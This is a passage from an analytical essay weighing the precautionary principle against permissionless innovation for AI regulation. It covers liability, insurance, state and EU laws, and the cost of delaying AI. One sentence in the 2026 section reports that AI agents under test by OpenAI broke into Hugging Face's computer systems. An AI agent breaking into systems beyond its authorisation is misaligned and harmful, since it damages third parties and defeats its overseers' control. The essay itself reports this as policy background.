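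Wood replied that AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, through hacking, design flaws or unforeseen interactions between systems, so the probabilities should be added. Both methods are needed, because probabilities are multiplied for the conditions within one route to disaster and added across separate routes. Five routes at 0.4 per cent each add up to about 2 per cent. By the formula above, that would justify blocking a system if wrongly permitting it did more than 49 times as much harm as wrongly blocking it. Multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities also gives too low a figure if the conditions tend to occur together, as they might if a deceptive AI is also harder to control.

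In a comment under Wood's post, More admitted he had been uneasy about multiplying the probabilities. He agreed that Wood's approach made sense for the full range of AI risks, but thought his own list of obstacles was still mostly appropriate for the specific scenario of AI doom. This part of his case concerns the size of *p*, which the proactionary principle does not determine.

More also denied wanting AI as quickly as possible without safety measures. He wrote that his proposals, which included holding creators and users of AI accountable through existing liability law, product recalls and insurance, would slow development compared with doing nothing. He opposed a central "Department of AI" because agencies have their own incentives and may be captured by the companies they regulate. He cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Wildavsky had also criticised. As More applies it, the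 principle allows caution but relies mainly on rules that take effect after harm occurs.

Wood argued that regulators should let people learn from errors that cause local harm, but need a different approach where an error could bring global "ruin". More replied that the question needed a longer discussion, and that in practice central regulation is nearly always harmful. That may be a good reason to distrust a new agency, but it doesn't imply that liability would work after a global catastrophe.

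More returned to the harm of holding back in an online debate in January 2026 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose author describes himself as firmly pro-AI, More emphasised the risk of not using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. He said that everyone now alive is dying of ageing and that AGI could help.

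The triage rule seems to favour going ahead because ageing is a known threat and an AI catastrophe is a hypothetical one, but More's argument also needs AGI to cure ageing, which is just as hypothetical. If officials demand proof of the danger before they restrict AI, they should not accept the cure on weaker evidence. Even if AGI would eventually cure ageing, a pause would cause the deaths only of people whom an earlier cure would have saved, not of everyone now alive. A catastrophe would also kill the people waiting for the cure.

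## Permissionless innovation and remedies after the harm

The measures More proposed for AI, such as liability law, recalls and insurance, mostly take effect after something has gone wrong. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) argues that officials should generally wait for harm before they act, unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. He has said that Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* inspired the book, and he shares Wildavsky's faith in trial and error.

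Thierer accepts that a government sometimes needs a rule in advance, but he wants its supporters to justify it with an analysis of benefits and costs, including opportunity costs. He complains that officials impose such rules too early. In 2013, for example, the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 home genetic test. The agency later let the test back on the market, but customers could get only limited results.

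### The internet as the model

Thierer's main evidence is the internet. Its forerunner, the ARPAnet, was a government network, and a 1982 MIT handbook warned students that sending email over it for profit was illegal. After the US government opened the internet to business in the early 1990s, anybody could start an online shop or a search engine without asking a regulator. Thierer's revised *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) treats the benefits people missed under the old ban as an opportunity cost. He thought the officials behind the ban probably couldn't imagine what they were giving up.

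The Clinton administration set out the new approach in its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* of 1997. In the passages Thierer quotes, the administration wrote that "the private sector should lead" and that governments should encourage industry to regulate itself. Where the government had to act, it should aim for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment for commerce". Congress passed two laws in the same spirit. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred discriminatory taxes on the internet. Section 230, a provision of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, protected websites from most liability for what their users post.

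Section 230 makes the internet an awkward model for a policy that relies on liability. Thierer thinks today's internet would probably not exist without it, because lawsuits might have ruined sites such as eBay, YouTube and Wikipedia. If he is right, the internet flourished because Congress spared companies much of the liability as well as the need for approval, so its history is weak evidence of how well courts correct harms afterwards. Thierer would hold the users who cause harm responsible instead of the website. That works when victims can find those users and the users can pay. If lawmakers gave AI developers the same protection, the victims of a disaster could sue only the person who had misused the model, who would usually have far less money than the developer.

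### What happens when harm appears

Suppose a company sells a home security camera, and a flaw in it lets strangers watch the owners. Under permissionless innovation, nobody had to approve the camera before it went on sale. When the owners find out about the flaw, they can sue under tort law, which makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause. If the company had promised that the camera was secure, they can also sue for breach of contract. Other manufacturers see what the flaw cost the company and check their own cameras. Thierer trusts courts to apply old principles to new products, and he quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who thinks courts have generally done this well.

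The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can also act against unfair or deceptive practices. To call a practice unfair, it must show that the injury is substantial, that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it, and that consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. The FTC's policy excludes "trivial or merely speculative harms", so this power does little against a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

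Thierer also relies on voluntary standards, such as designing products for privacy and security from the start. If a problem still calls for regulation, he would rather require companies to disclose information than restrict what they sell. Recalls and insurance also suit his approach, though his list of legal remedies does not include them. A recall limits the damage from cameras already in people's homes, and an insurer can charge a careless manufacturer more.

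Permissionless innovation still operates within existing law. Thierer points out that a large body of federal health and safety rules already covers many new devices, and some of those rules apply before sale. The camera case also goes well for reasons that have little to do with the policy. The owners can discover the flaw and trace it to the manufacturer, the damage is modest, and the manufacturer can afford to pay for it.

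### The exception for grave harms

Readers of the first edition mostly asked Thierer when it does make sense to regulate in advance, and he added a section to the second edition to answer them. He wrote that in some cases "the threat of tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm associated with new innovations" could justify "at least a light version of the precautionary principle". An accompanying table lists five conditions. Precaution might make sense when a harm is

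- highly probable,
- tangible, meaning physical,
- immediate,
- irreversible, and
- catastrophic.

According to the same table, precaution generally does not make sense for harms that are highly improbable, psychological, distant or unclear in timing, reversible, or trivial.

Thierer does not make clear whether a harm must meet all five conditions. His sentence lists only four, omitting high probability, and three pages later he writes of outcomes that are immediate, irreversible "or" catastrophic. He gives the restrictions on uranium and bazookas as examples of justified ones. Most bazooka owners would probably never kill anyone with one, and a country could survive the few who did, so the bazooka restriction would fail a test that required all five conditions. If one condition were enough, the exception would be very broad, because every death is irreversible.

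The difference matters most for an unlikely disaster. The strict reading requires all five conditions, so Thierer's exception does not cover such a disaster, and More's demand for a significant probability had the same problem. Yet the cost-benefit analysis that Thierer recommends might well favour a rule to prevent it. The strict reading also excludes a disaster ten years away, although the delay would give a government time to prepare.

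### What Europe's privacy law did to apps

Thierer argues that rules made in advance lead to fewer new products. One of the largest studies of this concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union law that took effect in May 2018. The GDPR requires companies to protect personal data by design and to have a legal basis, such as the user's consent, for processing it. Fines can reach 4 per cent of annual revenue or 20 million euros, whichever is larger. Developers do not need a licence, but they must comply before anyone suffers harm.

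In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019, checking each quarter which were still available and how much people used them. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before the GDPR took effect, and 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it did. The apps that left around that time accounted for only about 3 per cent of usage.

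The fall in new apps was more serious, with 47.2 per cent fewer entering the store after the law took effect. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, almost as much as the total. If developers could have told in advance which apps would succeed, they would have dropped only the failures. Peltzman had similarly concluded that a drug law reduced the number of good drugs along with the bad. Both findings support Thierer's view that a rule can eliminate successes nobody foresaw.

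Janßen and colleagues then built a model of demand and estimated consumers' eventual loss by removing 47.2 per cent of the apps that were in the store in 2017. Consumer surplus falls by 32 per cent if an app's success is completely unpredictable, and by 17.5 per cent if developers can predict it slightly, as the smaller fall in successful apps suggests. These figures are projections, rather than observed losses, for a distant future in which every app dates from after the law.

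The study has no control group, because the law affected apps all over the world. About 42 per cent of apps by developers in the European Union disappeared within a year, but so did between 38 and 50 per cent of those from six countries outside it. These similar rates could mean that the law's effects spread worldwide or that something else was the main cause.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed another cause for the disappearance of apps from Google's store. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it later removed those whose developers had not updated them. Apple, which had always removed old apps, saw no similar collapse in its store. Janßen and colleagues had noted that the vanished apps had received few updates and that apps asking for sensitive data were more likely to disappear, which they took as signs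 of the law's effect. But Google's removals would also have included neglected apps, and the company was also acting against apps that broke its privacy rules.

Google's purge is a weaker explanation for the fall in new apps, because entry into Apple's store also dropped by about half. But entry began to fall before the law took effect. Developers may have been preparing for it, as Janßen and colleagues believe, or the market for apps may have been filling up. Their survey of 650 German developers provides more direct evidence. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The law almost certainly prevented some apps, but how many is uncertain. The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

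The 32 per cent figure also leaves out what people gained in privacy. Janßen and colleagues put the loss from missing apps at $28.74 per user a year, and the gain from apps requesting less sensitive data at between $1.13 and $11.25. However, they had little confidence in the dollar value of their surplus estimate, and using the 17.5 per cent loss instead lowers the $28.74 to about $16. The comparison omits the value of the right to have data erased and of better security against theft. The researchers were careful not to conclude that the law was a mistake.

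### Whether the internet is a fair test

A podcast page from the investment firm a16z calls the American internet "perhaps the best example" of permissionless innovation. Almost any policy looks sound when its supporters choose the best example, which is a good reason for caution about this one. Thalidomide was also a permissionless innovation, since it went on sale in West Germany without effective drug regulation. A fair test would group technologies by the rules they faced at the start, before anyone knew how they would turn out, and then compare all the results. Neither Thierer's success story nor the thalidomide case provides that comparison.

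Thierer does make two comparisons, which are better evidence than a single success. He compares the internet before and after the government opened it to business, and the United States with regions that regulate first, which he says have produced fewer great technology companies. Both comparisons have problems. Web browsers and cheaper computers arrived at about the same time as commercial freedom, and the earlier ban on commercial use was a condition for using a publicly funded network, not a safety rule. American companies also had a huge single market and plenty of investment capital, which would have helped them under stricter laws too.

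People also disagree about how well the internet turned out. A guest on Chicago Booth's *Can Democracy Coexist with Big Tech?* argued that democratic governments, above all the United States, had failed to put sufficient checks on technology companies. The guest thought governments should have controlled spyware much faster and more strictly. Thierer could reasonably answer that the benefits have been far larger than harms of this kind.

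Even if he is right about that, a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. A technology with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe will almost certainly not cause one, and its record will then look as good as that of a safe technology.

### When a company cannot pay

Suppose an AI company has $10 billion in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But a court cannot collect more than the company owns, so the company's expected liability is at most 1 per cent of its assets, or $100 million. That is at most one cent for every dollar of expected harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell.

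That weakens the company's reasons to be careful. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and halves the chance of disaster. It reduces the expected harm by $5 billion, so society should want it. But it reduces the company's expected liability by only $50 million, so a company that cares only about profits will not buy it, and one that does must compete with rivals that have not. The managers may still spend the money because they don't want to kill people, but the law does not give them enough reason to.

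Such a company also won't voluntarily insure itself against the full loss, since it would be paying premiums to cover damages it could never have paid. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, which have been small enough for insurers to pay.

The strict reading of Thierer's exception does the most harm when a disaster is improbable but very large. A 1 per cent chance of disaster would be too low to justify a rule in advance under that reading, and the harm would be too large for liability to deter. A government that applied the strict reading and otherwise relied on liability would have no effective protection against such a disaster.

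### Charging for a disaster in advance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He therefore wants courts to charge companies for that risk earlier, while they can still pay. His proposal combines strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages.

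Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI with blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. His *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that under current rules, the victims of an AI system would have to prove negligence. That may be very hard when even the developer doesn't fully understand why the system failed. Compulsory insurance would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities.

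Punitive damages are payments on top of compensation. Weil would have courts award them after a near miss, when a failure that might have caused a catastrophe causes a smaller accident. Suppose the fault in the company's system has a 50 per cent chance of first causing an accident that injures only a few people. If a court would then add $20 billion in punitive damages, the company's expected liability rises to about $10 billion, roughly equal to the expected harm.

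But the company owns only $10 billion, so without insurance it would go bankrupt before paying in full, and its expected liability would be about $5 billion, still fifty times what it was before. The $1 billion safety measure now makes sense if it halves the chance of the minor accident as well, because it saves the company $2.5 billion. A requirement to carry $20 billion in cover would close the rest of the gap if an insurer would sell it at a price that matched the risk.

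### Objections to Weil's proposal

The company might prevent the near misses and leave the catastrophe as likely as before. In the same example, a $100 million fix that stopped only the minor accidents would save the company about $5 billion in liability. That would make it a better investment than the real safety measure, but it would also remove the warning that minor accidents give everyone.

Weil concedes this danger. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm also reduce the risk of the larger one. That condition removes the reward for hiding the warning signs, but it also leaves courts no basis for awarding the damages if a catastrophe would arise from a different fault than the everyday accidents, or would come without any accident first.

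*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises legal and practical objections. Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution and require a major change throughout tort law. Judges and juries would have to estimate how closely an accident was connected with a disaster that had never happened. Companies would find it hard to predict the awards, which might therefore do little to make them more careful. A jury estimating the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe faces the same Knightian uncertainty as a regulator, with less time and usually less expertise.

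The same paper prefers a scheme in which the government insures developers against the largest losses and charges each one according to its risk. This would reduce litigation and make it clearer to companies what to fix, but only if someone could set the charges accurately. It could not compensate anyone after an existential disaster, because the government would be judgment-proof too. Charging developers in advance might still deter them from risking such a disaster.

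Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, takes nuclear power as a model. He would make AI developers alone strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses, but would cap their liability and require them to carry insurance. He expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and even lobby for stricter regulation, since they would pay the claims. A cap makes the risk easier to insure, but it leaves part of the loss with the victims or the state. If the cap were $10 billion, the company in the example would face the same $100 million of expected liability for the disaster as it did without insurance, so any further caution would have to come from the insurer's supervision.

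Trout does not see insurance as a substitute for regulation. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mainly fill the gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees with them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* because he thinks liability deals most directly with the central problem of frontier AI. He says most critics of his proposal doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that legislators would adopt it.

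Compulsory insurance would also end permission by default for the developers it covered. A company that must have cover before it trains a dangerous model needs an insurer's consent, and if no insurer will sell the policy, the requirement works as a ban. Thierer might still prefer this to a licensing agency because, if one insurer refuses, the company can ask another. That choice helps when most insurers are too cautious, but it also means a single careless insurer could let a company train a model that the others had refused to cover for good reason.

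## How these arguments entered AI policy

Thierer was applying permissionless innovation to AI by 2017, when hardly any government had an AI law. Governments have since proposed many such laws, and politicians have used his arguments and Wildavsky's to veto or override them. From the beginning, advocates both doubted the danger of AI and objected to the burdens of preventing it. As AI systems grew more capable, some advocates put more weight on the second objection, but the shift was small because they had already been making it.

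### From science fiction to existential risk

Thierer, O'Sullivan and Russell (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, wrote that many people's understanding of AI came largely from dystopian films, television and books. They accepted that experts had made some gloomy predictions "more tethered in reality", and cited Bostrom, but they mainly discussed the problems of unemployment, privacy and discrimination. They expected most AI of the next few decades to remain "weak and highly specialized", giving the example of a share-trading program that could not suggest three Chinese restaurants.

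That forecast held for about five years. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could discuss both shares and restaurants, and general-purpose models like it are now the main target of AI safety laws. The mistake weakens the paper's case for patience, because a program that does one job is much less likely to cause a catastrophe than one that can attempt almost any job.

The same paper also quantified the harm precaution could do, citing a projection that if regulation slowed the arrival of driverless cars by 5 per cent, 15,500 more people would die on the roads over 31 years. O'Sullivan, in *Don't Let Regulators Ruin AI*, likewise called the threat from precautionary regulation "considerable".

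The plainest doubt about the danger came in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin wrote for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. They wrote that Elon Musk was "completely wrong" to call AI a fundamental risk to civilization. They quoted the head of a robotics company, who thought an AI scientist was as likely to build Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, as someone was to build the space station from Lego by accident. The comparison misses the accident that safety researchers fear, which is losing control of the very capable AI that companies are trying hard to build.

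Castro and McLaughlin accepted precaution for nuclear power, because a mistake there can be catastrophic. For AI they preferred an "innovation principle", under which governments encourage new technology and regulate case by case. They argued that the overwhelming majority of innovations pose modest risks that are "not irreversible". By that reasoning, the principle would not apply to an AI system that could cause a catastrophe, so their opposition to precaution depends on whether they are right about how dangerous AI is.

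The advocates draw opposite lessons from nuclear power, the technology that both sides most often compare with AI. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer calls it "the ultimate example" of an industry that precaution has stopped.

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in AI companies, conceded less than either. In *AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) denied that AI was killer software that would decide to murder everyone, and wrote that people own and control it like any other technology. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported his view that every new technology sets off a moral panic. He called those who spread the panic "Baptists" and those who exploit it "Bootleggers", after the Baptists whose principles were served by America's ban on alcohol and the bootleggers who profited from it.

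Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen put much more weight on the harm precaution could do. He claimed that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Fortune, 2023). According to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, he also described a campaign against technology and life that went by names such as "existential risk" and the "Precautionary Principle". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that he would have made a powerful argument that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself if he had left out this list of enemies.

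That argument requires comparing how many people AI would save with how many it might kill, but the manifesto's claim about lost lives covers only the people saved. Andreessen treated existential risk as propaganda, which amounts to assuming that AI would kill no one.

### What Thierer conceded in 2023

Thierer's position changed more. By then he had moved to the R Street Institute, another Washington think tank. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) asked whether global controls on AI could work and whether they might create "even bigger" existential risks. Both questions are compatible with believing that AI is dangerous. He also listed the drawbacks of "saying no" to a technology, including higher prices, fewer jobs and lost lessons from trial and error.

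He conceded that some precautionary regulation of military robots might be necessary, writing that everyone would agree the risks they pose are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic". Those are three of the five conditions in his 2016 exception. He did not require the other two, that the harm be highly probable and immediate, although the 2017 paper had listed all five in a footnote and he joined all five with "and" in the R Street interview. An AI system that escaped human control could do harm at least as irreversible and catastrophic as a robot army could. If three conditions are enough to justify precautionary regulation of the robots, he needs another reason to exempt the AI system.

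Thierer's argument is mostly practical. Governments can track drones and robots because they are physical objects, whereas computer code is intangible and can spread easily. This may show that a rule against dangerous AI would be hard to enforce, but the danger might still justify one.

Thierer also replied to Bostrom's claim that trial and error does not work for existential risks. He argued that this did not make precaution the right default, because Bostrom himself thought that stopping technological development would require ending invention almost everywhere. This is a good argument against halting all technology, but Bostrom wanted only "limited curtailments", with governments slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Thierer acknowledged this and objected that Bostrom's methods of control had serious drawbacks and limits.

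In a 2023 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer called government control of computing and science a "very real existential risk" and powerful AGI a hypothetical one. Although authoritarian governments exist, a limit on frontier AI would lead to one only through several uncertain steps, and Thierer would not normally let a regulator act on such a long chain of speculation.

Thierer now had a better argument for people who took the danger of AI seriously, but he still told everyone else that it was exaggerated. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, called 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for panics about AI. In an online comment recommending *Searching for Safety*, Thierer wrote that his next book would extend Wildavsky's framework to AI risk.

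### Newsom's veto and Vance's speech

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first American bill to put heavy duties on the developers of frontier AI. Thierer and colleagues had complained in 2017 that regulating AI made little sense until policymakers defined it. The bill dealt with that problem by covering models that used more than a set amount of computing power and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as an attack causing mass casualties, but they would have judged that risk themselves, without needing state approval.

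Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he warned that a law aimed at the largest models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. This objection concerns how much of the danger the law would remove, the *r* in the earlier calculation. Thierer makes a similar point in the R Street Institute interview, where he denies that a more powerful system is necessarily more dangerous. Newsom also feared "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", which is an argument from opportunity cost.

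Newsom's first reason is incomplete, because a law that covers only the largest models can still reduce the danger from those models. It does harm only if it makes people careless about smaller models, and he offered no evidence that it would. But he did not share the advocates' preference for waiting. He wrote in the same message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law on the same subject.

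Vice President JD Vance relied much more heavily on opportunity cost. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and said the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He asserted the conclusion of a cost-benefit analysis without estimating what regulation would cost or how much danger it would remove.

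Vance also suspected that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. Andreessen makes the same complaint about bootleggers, and Thierer says in the R Street interview that AI companies want a "regulatory moat". They may be right about some companies. But a rule that suits a large company can still make people safer, just as a pollution limit can clean a river while driving a small factory out of business. The suspicion is a better argument for exempting small firms than for having no rule.

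### The attempts to override state laws

Thierer had meanwhile been opposing individual state bills. His list of publications on the Technology Liberation Front (2022) blog, which he kept updating, includes testimony against a Connecticut bill and a letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin against a bill there, both from February 2025. In March, Youngkin vetoed the Virginia bill, which dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Such discrimination is serious, but courts can often correct it, so the case for waiting to regulate is stronger there than for frontier AI.

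In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the moratorium objected to a "patchwork" of state rules, and Senator Ted Cruz pointed to the light regulation of the early internet. Thierer had proposed a similar "learning period" in 2024, modelled on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. That law was a poor precedent because it dealt only with taxes, while the moratorium would have suspended protections against harm without replacing them with a federal safety law.

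The patchwork argument also conflicts with Wildavsky's preference for many separate trials over one central decision. Fifty states with different AI laws look like the kind of experiment he recommended. Cruz's side can fairly reply that the experiments may not be separate. A company that sells one model nationwide may have to build it to satisfy the strictest state, and that state then decides for everybody. This is a serious problem if a state dictates how a model must behave, but much less so if the state only requires a company to publish a safety plan, because the company can publish the same plan everywhere.

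The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had negotiated a compromise and then abandoned it, argued that Congress should not block the states before it had passed its own protections for children and others online. Her objection concerned harms that were already visible and didn't depend on believing in an AI catastrophe.

After a second attempt in Congress failed, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. In it, he criticized "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" for making compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and said Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws his administration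 considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so companies still have to obey them until a court or Congress overrides them.

The order's main argument is about compliance costs, which are part of *C* in the earlier calculation. This argument has some force against laws that apply to any company using AI to make decisions about people. It is weaker against SB 53 because most of that law's duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, far more than a typical start-up earns.

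### Competition with China

Vance and Trump both added that the United States must stay ahead of its rivals, and Trump's order describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy". This argument is separate from those of Wildavsky, Sunstein and More. Someone can make it while agreeing that AI is very dangerous and that precautions have few drawbacks, because it depends on what other countries will do.

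Thierer gave a fuller version of the argument in 2023. He called bans and pauses futile because many nations would refuse to give up capabilities that their adversaries were developing, and he wanted the United States to match its adversaries. If he is right, an American pause would remove little of the danger, since another country would build the same systems, and it would put the United States at a military disadvantage. This is a strong objection to a pause by one country, but it has almost no bearing on a duty to report accidents, which a company can fulfil without slowing its research. The rivalry is also a reason to adopt some safety rules, such as duties to protect models from theft by foreign governments.

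Thierer also argued that international agreements would be futile, but his evidence is mixed. He quoted a Brookings scholar who pointed out that uranium and centrifuges are hard to obtain, while data and computing power are readily available. He cited a 2016 article for the claim that people can do AI research at home on ordinary computers. They can, but training a frontier model requires large data centres full of specialized chips, which inspectors could find.

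The world had more than 63,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s and fewer than 14,000 when he wrote. He accepted that international efforts had helped, but thought nobody could tell how much of the decline was due to them and how much to the high cost of making the weapons. The cost of training a frontier model should help an AI treaty in the same way, but copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so a treaty would have to work before or during training.

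### What the laws require

Opponents often describe AI laws as the precautionary principle in practice. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* says that the states have rejected Thierer's default in favour of "omni-purpose frameworks and broad compliance duties". Whether the precautionary label is fair depends on what a law requires of developers. ITIF had sorted precautionary policies into outright bans, bans that last until the government gives special approval, and burdensome conditions. The second type is the strong precautionary principle, which people have often proposed for AI. The 2017 paper listed several such proposals, including a federal agency to certify AI systems as safe, but the main laws on frontier models are milder.

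| Law | Approval before release | Disclosure | Outside audit | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | None, but the developer must notify the European Commission | Technical documentation, a public summary of training data, reports of serious incidents | No regular audit, but the Commission can evaluate a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
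| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | None, but the developer must hold back an unreasonably risky model | Safety plan, reports of incidents within 72 hours | Every year | Lawsuits by the state attorney general |
| California SB 53 | None | Safety framework, a report on each new model, reports of critical incidents, usually within 15 days | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Safety framework, reports of incidents within 72 hours | None | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

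The European Union asks the most of developers. Besides the duties in the table, they must test their most capable models, reduce any serious risks they find and protect the models against theft. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn. The AI Act's rules for other systems come closer to the strong form. They ban a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and require a check before companies can sell systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring. Companies usually carry out this check themselves.

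SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws. A developer decides what goes into its safety framework and whether to release its model. California can penalize a company for breaking its published promises, but not for making weak ones. The New York legislature's original bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had it rewritten along the lines of SB 53 before it became law. Both laws impose rules before any harm occurs, but they are not precautionary in the strong sense, because they rely on disclosure, which Thierer himself prefers to restrictions.

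Official estimates of what such rules cost are scarce. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. These figures cover software for uses such as hiring and predate the duties lawmakers added for general-purpose models, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of regulating frontier AI.

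Under the break-even calculation used earlier for a $10 billion rule, a disclosure law would need to reduce risk by much less. Suppose ten frontier developers each spend $10 million a year on writing frameworks and reporting incidents. The total cost is $100 million, or about one induced death a year. To break even, the law would only have to reduce the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people by 1 in 10 million. Even so, nobody can show that publishing a framework reduces the risk by that much. Critics of these laws would do better to argue that disclosure achieves too little, or that it will lead to stricter rules that delay useful products, than to object to the paperwork.

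The laws do little about liability, which critics of precaution usually offer as the alternative. None makes developers strictly liable for a catastrophe, as Weil proposes, and in 2025 the Commission abandoned a directive that would have made it easier for people to sue over harm from AI. The critics' support for liability also has limits. Thierer and colleagues warned that an "overly strict liability regime" can also discourage innovation, and they advised governments to keep and expand immunities like the one in Section 230. They had good reasons for each piece of advice, but a government that both rejected preventive rules and protected developers from lawsuits would have given up both ways of making developers careful.

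### Pacing and self-policing in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, responded to growing concern about frontier AI with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally, the news agency ANI reported that month. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

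Andreessen's charge of bootlegging is an obvious reply to a company that calls for restraint. It doesn't fit the evaluators well, because they burden Anthropic and keep no competitor out of the market. It is more plausible against an agreement on pace, because companies that agree to slow down together are also agreeing to compete less, even if they do it for safety. Their customers would have reason to want a government or court to check the terms.

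On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

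The accord is close to the "soft law" that Thierer has recommended for AI since 2017, in which companies, governments and others negotiate codes of conduct and best practices. In a 2023 paper, he suggested that such arrangements might be the only option even where precaution was justified. They are quick to adopt and easy to revise, and the accord includes an outside auditor, which SB 53 does not. But California can fine a company that breaks its published safety framework, while a company that ignores the accord risks only its reputation, and those whose models would fail the audit have the most to gain from dropping it.

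## What a delay in AI would cost

Neither the American laws on frontier AI nor the White House accord makes developers wait, but a pause or a licensing scheme would. Andreessen objects that slowing AI causes deaths. He is probably right that it would cause some, because people die every day of diseases that better technology might cure. The important questions are how many people would die because of the delay and whether it would save more.

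### The break-even reduction in risk

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent a share *s* of those deaths, and that a government delays it by a year. The cures then arrive a year late, and 60 million × *s* people die who would otherwise have lived. Extinction would kill all 8 billion, so lowering the chance of it by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. If only lives now being lived count, the year's delay breaks even when it lowers the chance of human extinction by

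0.75 × *s* percentage points.

If AI would prevent every death (*s* = 1), the delay has to lower existential risk by 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths (*s* = 0.1), 0.075 points is enough, or about 1 chance in 1,300. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of this risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Someone who accepts 5 per cent should support a year's delay if it would remove 15 per cent of that risk when *s* = 1, or 1.5 per cent of it when *s* = 0.1. The required reduction would be smaller if the delay also prevented lesser AI disasters.

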